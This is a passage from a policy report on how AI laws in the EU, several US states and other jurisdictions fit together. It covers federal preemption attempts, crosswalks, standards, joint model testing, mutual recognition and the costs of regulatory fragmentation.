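Some of these differences would disappear if Congress or the courts overrode state laws on AI. Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI rules in 2025 and dropped it. That December, President Trump signed an executive order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlining limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. The order does not itself repeal any state law. EPIC, an American privacy group, has contested every federal move of this kind since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026).

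The most serious attempt in Congress was a June 2026 draft bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In exchange, the leading developers would have faced audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). On 4 November there was still no general federal law on private AI systems (張, *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查*, 2026).

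Meanwhile, the states are preparing to enforce their laws. New York opened its registration portal for large developers on 10 November, and a week later the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce AI law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Smith expects the patchwork to survive the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections but thinks a federal standard and closer ties with Europe are now possible (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026).

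A federal law would make compliance simpler within the United States but wouldn't necessarily bring American rules closer to anyone else's. If Congress copied the states' threshold of 10²⁶, EU law would still cover the example model and US law would still exempt it.

### Crosswalks and standards

A crosswalk is a table that matches the requirements of one framework to those of another. Singapore and NIST, the American standards agency, published one in 2023 for Singapore's AI testing framework and NIST's guide to managing AI risks. Japan and the United States did the same in 2024 for Japan's business guidelines. A compliance officer can use such a table to see that a risk assessment written for one framework also addresses a requirement of the other.

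Crosswalks take little work to produce, and they are probably the best way to avoid accidental duplication. But these ones match voluntary frameworks, under which no company needs an official's approval. A crosswalk between the EU's code of practice and New York's law would be more useful to the example company. It would show many matching headings, along with differences that a crosswalk can't remove, such as the deadline for reporting a single death, which is ten days under the EU code and 72 hours under New York's law.

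Technical standards go further because they describe how to do something. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, an independent auditor can certify that a company has suitable procedures, including a process for assessing risks. The certificate doesn't show that a particular model passed a particular test.

California requires large developers to explain how their safety frameworks incorporate national and international standards, but the law doesn't treat compliance with any of them as sufficient. In the EU, a company that follows an officially recognised European standard gets a "presumption of conformity", which means officials assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. An ISO certificate alone doesn't give a company this presumption. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, have been writing the standards for high-risk systems, and their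 delays were one reason the EU postponed the duties for those systems. For now, the company in the example has to rely on the code of practice.

European standards could therefore reduce fragmentation or add to it. If CEN and CENELEC adopt ISO methods, the same tests could be accepted in Europe and familiar elsewhere. If they write their own because the ISO methods don't fit the AI Act, companies will have two sets to follow. There is a decent case for separate European standards, since an international standard for company management was not designed to protect fundamental rights.

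### Joint tests, Hiroshima reports and the G7's plan

The AI safety institutes have gone furthest in producing evidence that several countries could use, through their joint tests. The American institute also has agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI to evaluate models before release, according to CSIS.

These tests are separate from most legal duties, and the institutes generally don't decide whether a company has complied with a law. The example company could send a British evaluation to the EU's AI Office as supporting evidence. The Office might find it persuasive, but it doesn't have to accept the result or skip its own evaluation.

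The case that the Hiroshima reports help rules work together is weaker. The OECD says that version 2.0 of the Reporting Framework "supports interoperability and consistency", partly because it aligns with other common approaches to managing risk. But the OECD's launch announcement doesn't name any regulator that accepts a report in place of a legal filing. This is unsurprising because nobody verifies the substance of the reports, and many describe a whole company instead of one model. A developer can still save some writing by copying paragraphs from its report into a filing.

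In May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7 (2026) called the Reporting Framework a platform to "advance coherence" in how organisations assess and report risks. Their declaration set no deadline for the planned talks on making risk assessments comparable and did not name the frameworks to compare.

Comparable assessments would still be useful. If one company calls a model's cyber capabilities "high" and another calls them "critical", an official needs to know whether the second model is more dangerous or the company just uses a different scale. A shared scale would let officials understand each other's assessments, which they need to do before they can accept them.

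The G7 had made some progress by October, when its chair stated that members' approaches were already converging in several respects, as 春夏冬 reported. Besides the institutes' network, the chair's statement listed the Hiroshima reports and the standards of ISO/IEC, CEN-CENELEC and ETSI (another European standards body) as work that members could use. All of this would rely on voluntary cooperation with developers, and the statement did not commit any regulator to accepting the results.

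### Whether any regulator accepts another's evidence

Medicines regulators already practise mutual recognition. Since 2019 American and EU authorities have been able to rely on each other's inspections of most factories that make human medicines, so a factory in Ireland doesn't normally need separate visits from both. Before agreeing to this, each side spent years checking whether the other's inspectors were good enough. No comparable arrangement seems to exist for AI.

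A few AI laws allow something similar. The EU's AI Act lets testing bodies in other countries assess high-risk systems if those countries have an agreement with the EU, but there appears to be no such agreement for AI. California officials can decide that a federal incident-reporting rule is at least as strict as the state's, which would let developers comply by following the federal rule. This would recognize another authority's process, but only for incident reports and only under federal rules.

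Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, gives legal weight to outside frameworks. A company that finds and fixes its own violation can have a defence if it substantially follows NIST's guidance or another recognised framework for managing AI risks. This still falls short of accepting another regulator's decision, because a Texas court would decide whether the company had followed the framework.

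California's and New York's frontier AI laws are the best example of rules that work together. They set the same compute and revenue thresholds and require similar documents, so a developer can write one safety framework for both. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds the same basic structure of transparency, frameworks and incident reporting in Illinois. The states copied from one another, which is closer to harmonisation than to recognition. But a company still has to register separately in New York and report some incidents there much sooner than in California.

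### What fragmentation costs

No one seems to have published a measurement of what differences between AI laws cost. The available estimates concern other fields or the cost of a single law.

| Estimate | Who produced it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $98 billion to $112 billion a year | ITIF, which receives money from technology companies, in 2022 | The cost to out-of-state businesses if all 50 American states passed their own privacy laws |
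| $780 billion a year, or 5 to 10 percent of revenue for the firms surveyed | The International Federation of Accountants and Business at OECD, an employers' group, in 2018 | Differences between countries' financial rules |
| €31 billion over five years | The Center for Data Innovation, which is part of ITIF, in 2021 | The whole cost to Europe of the AI Act as first proposed |
| About €6,000 to €7,000 per high-risk system, plus the cost of verification | Researchers working for the European Commission, in 2021 | Compliance with the same proposal, for a system that costs €170,000 |

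The last two figures concern the same proposed law, which is a reason to treat such figures with caution. Some of the Commission's researchers objected that the Center for Data Innovation had misused their work, partly by applying costs for high-risk systems to AI that the proposal would barely have regulated. The Commission was also proposing the law and the Center was criticising it, so both had an interest in the result.

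Neither figure measures the cost of fragmentation, which is what a company spends on complying with every jurisdiction's rules minus what it would spend under a single rule that protected people equally well. For the company in the example, writing a safety framework would not count, because it would need one anyway. The extra cost would come from reading seven sets of rules, adapting documents, filing separate reports and repeating tests when one regulator won't accept those done for another.

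These costs are probably quite small for the largest developers, because training a frontier model costs far more than hiring a few more lawyers. Most small firms fall below the thresholds. The complaint that fragmentation protects incumbents is therefore weaker for frontier laws than for rules on hiring software, which can apply to a company with ten employees. Delays might cost more than paperwork, but nobody has separated delays caused by differing rules from delays caused by unfinished products.

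### Applying the strictest rule everywhere

Companies may solve this problem themselves by applying the strictest rule everywhere, and there is some evidence for this. CSIS cites a 2025 study by Oxford researchers that found a great deal of alignment between companies' own safety frameworks and the EU's code. According to 張, OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed having similar laws in two large states.

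The example company could sensibly treat the model as a systemic risk everywhere, write one framework that covers the EU's longer list of risks, and prepare a first incident report within 24 hours. It would then be ready for every deadline in the EU and the American states, and for a lower California threshold of 10²⁵.

The main difficulty is that no jurisdiction has the strictest rules on everything. The EU covers more models and more risks, New York has a shorter deadline for reporting a single death, and Illinois has stricter rules on outside audits. A company whose customers want to discuss Chinese politics freely can't apply China's content rules worldwide. A company that wants to follow the strictest rules therefore has to combine them from several laws and update the combination whenever one of those laws changes.

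A company's voluntary practice also gives officials no rights. A company that treats a Californian incident as though California's law applied can still decide what to disclose and when, and it can drop the practice next year. The public learned about the Hugging Face incident because OpenAI disclosed it. A less open company might have told only the authorities that could fine it for staying silent.

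### What would show that the rules work together

The best evidence that the rules work together would be a regulator's decision to accept a report or test result produced for another regulator. For example, the EU's AI Office might agree that a report filed with New York meets its requirement for a first notice of the same incident. Or officials in both places might use one institute's test of a model without asking the developer to repeat it. Either would be more convincing than another document mapping one framework onto another or a statement about convergence.

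Researchers will be able to look for such cases from 2027, when New York's law is in force alongside California's and the EU's. They could ask a few developers for their filings on the same model in each place, then check how much text the developers reused, which tests they repeated and how often an official asked for information that another official already had. Some filings are confidential, so regulators would have to cooperate or publish the figures themselves.

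Officials are still making many of the practical choices. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that how California implements its law will affect AI governance around the world. New York's DIGIT is also new and has no existing forms to replace. The two states and the AI Office could agree on a common incident form without changing any legal threshold or deadline. Officials would then not have to translate reports from another regulator's categories.
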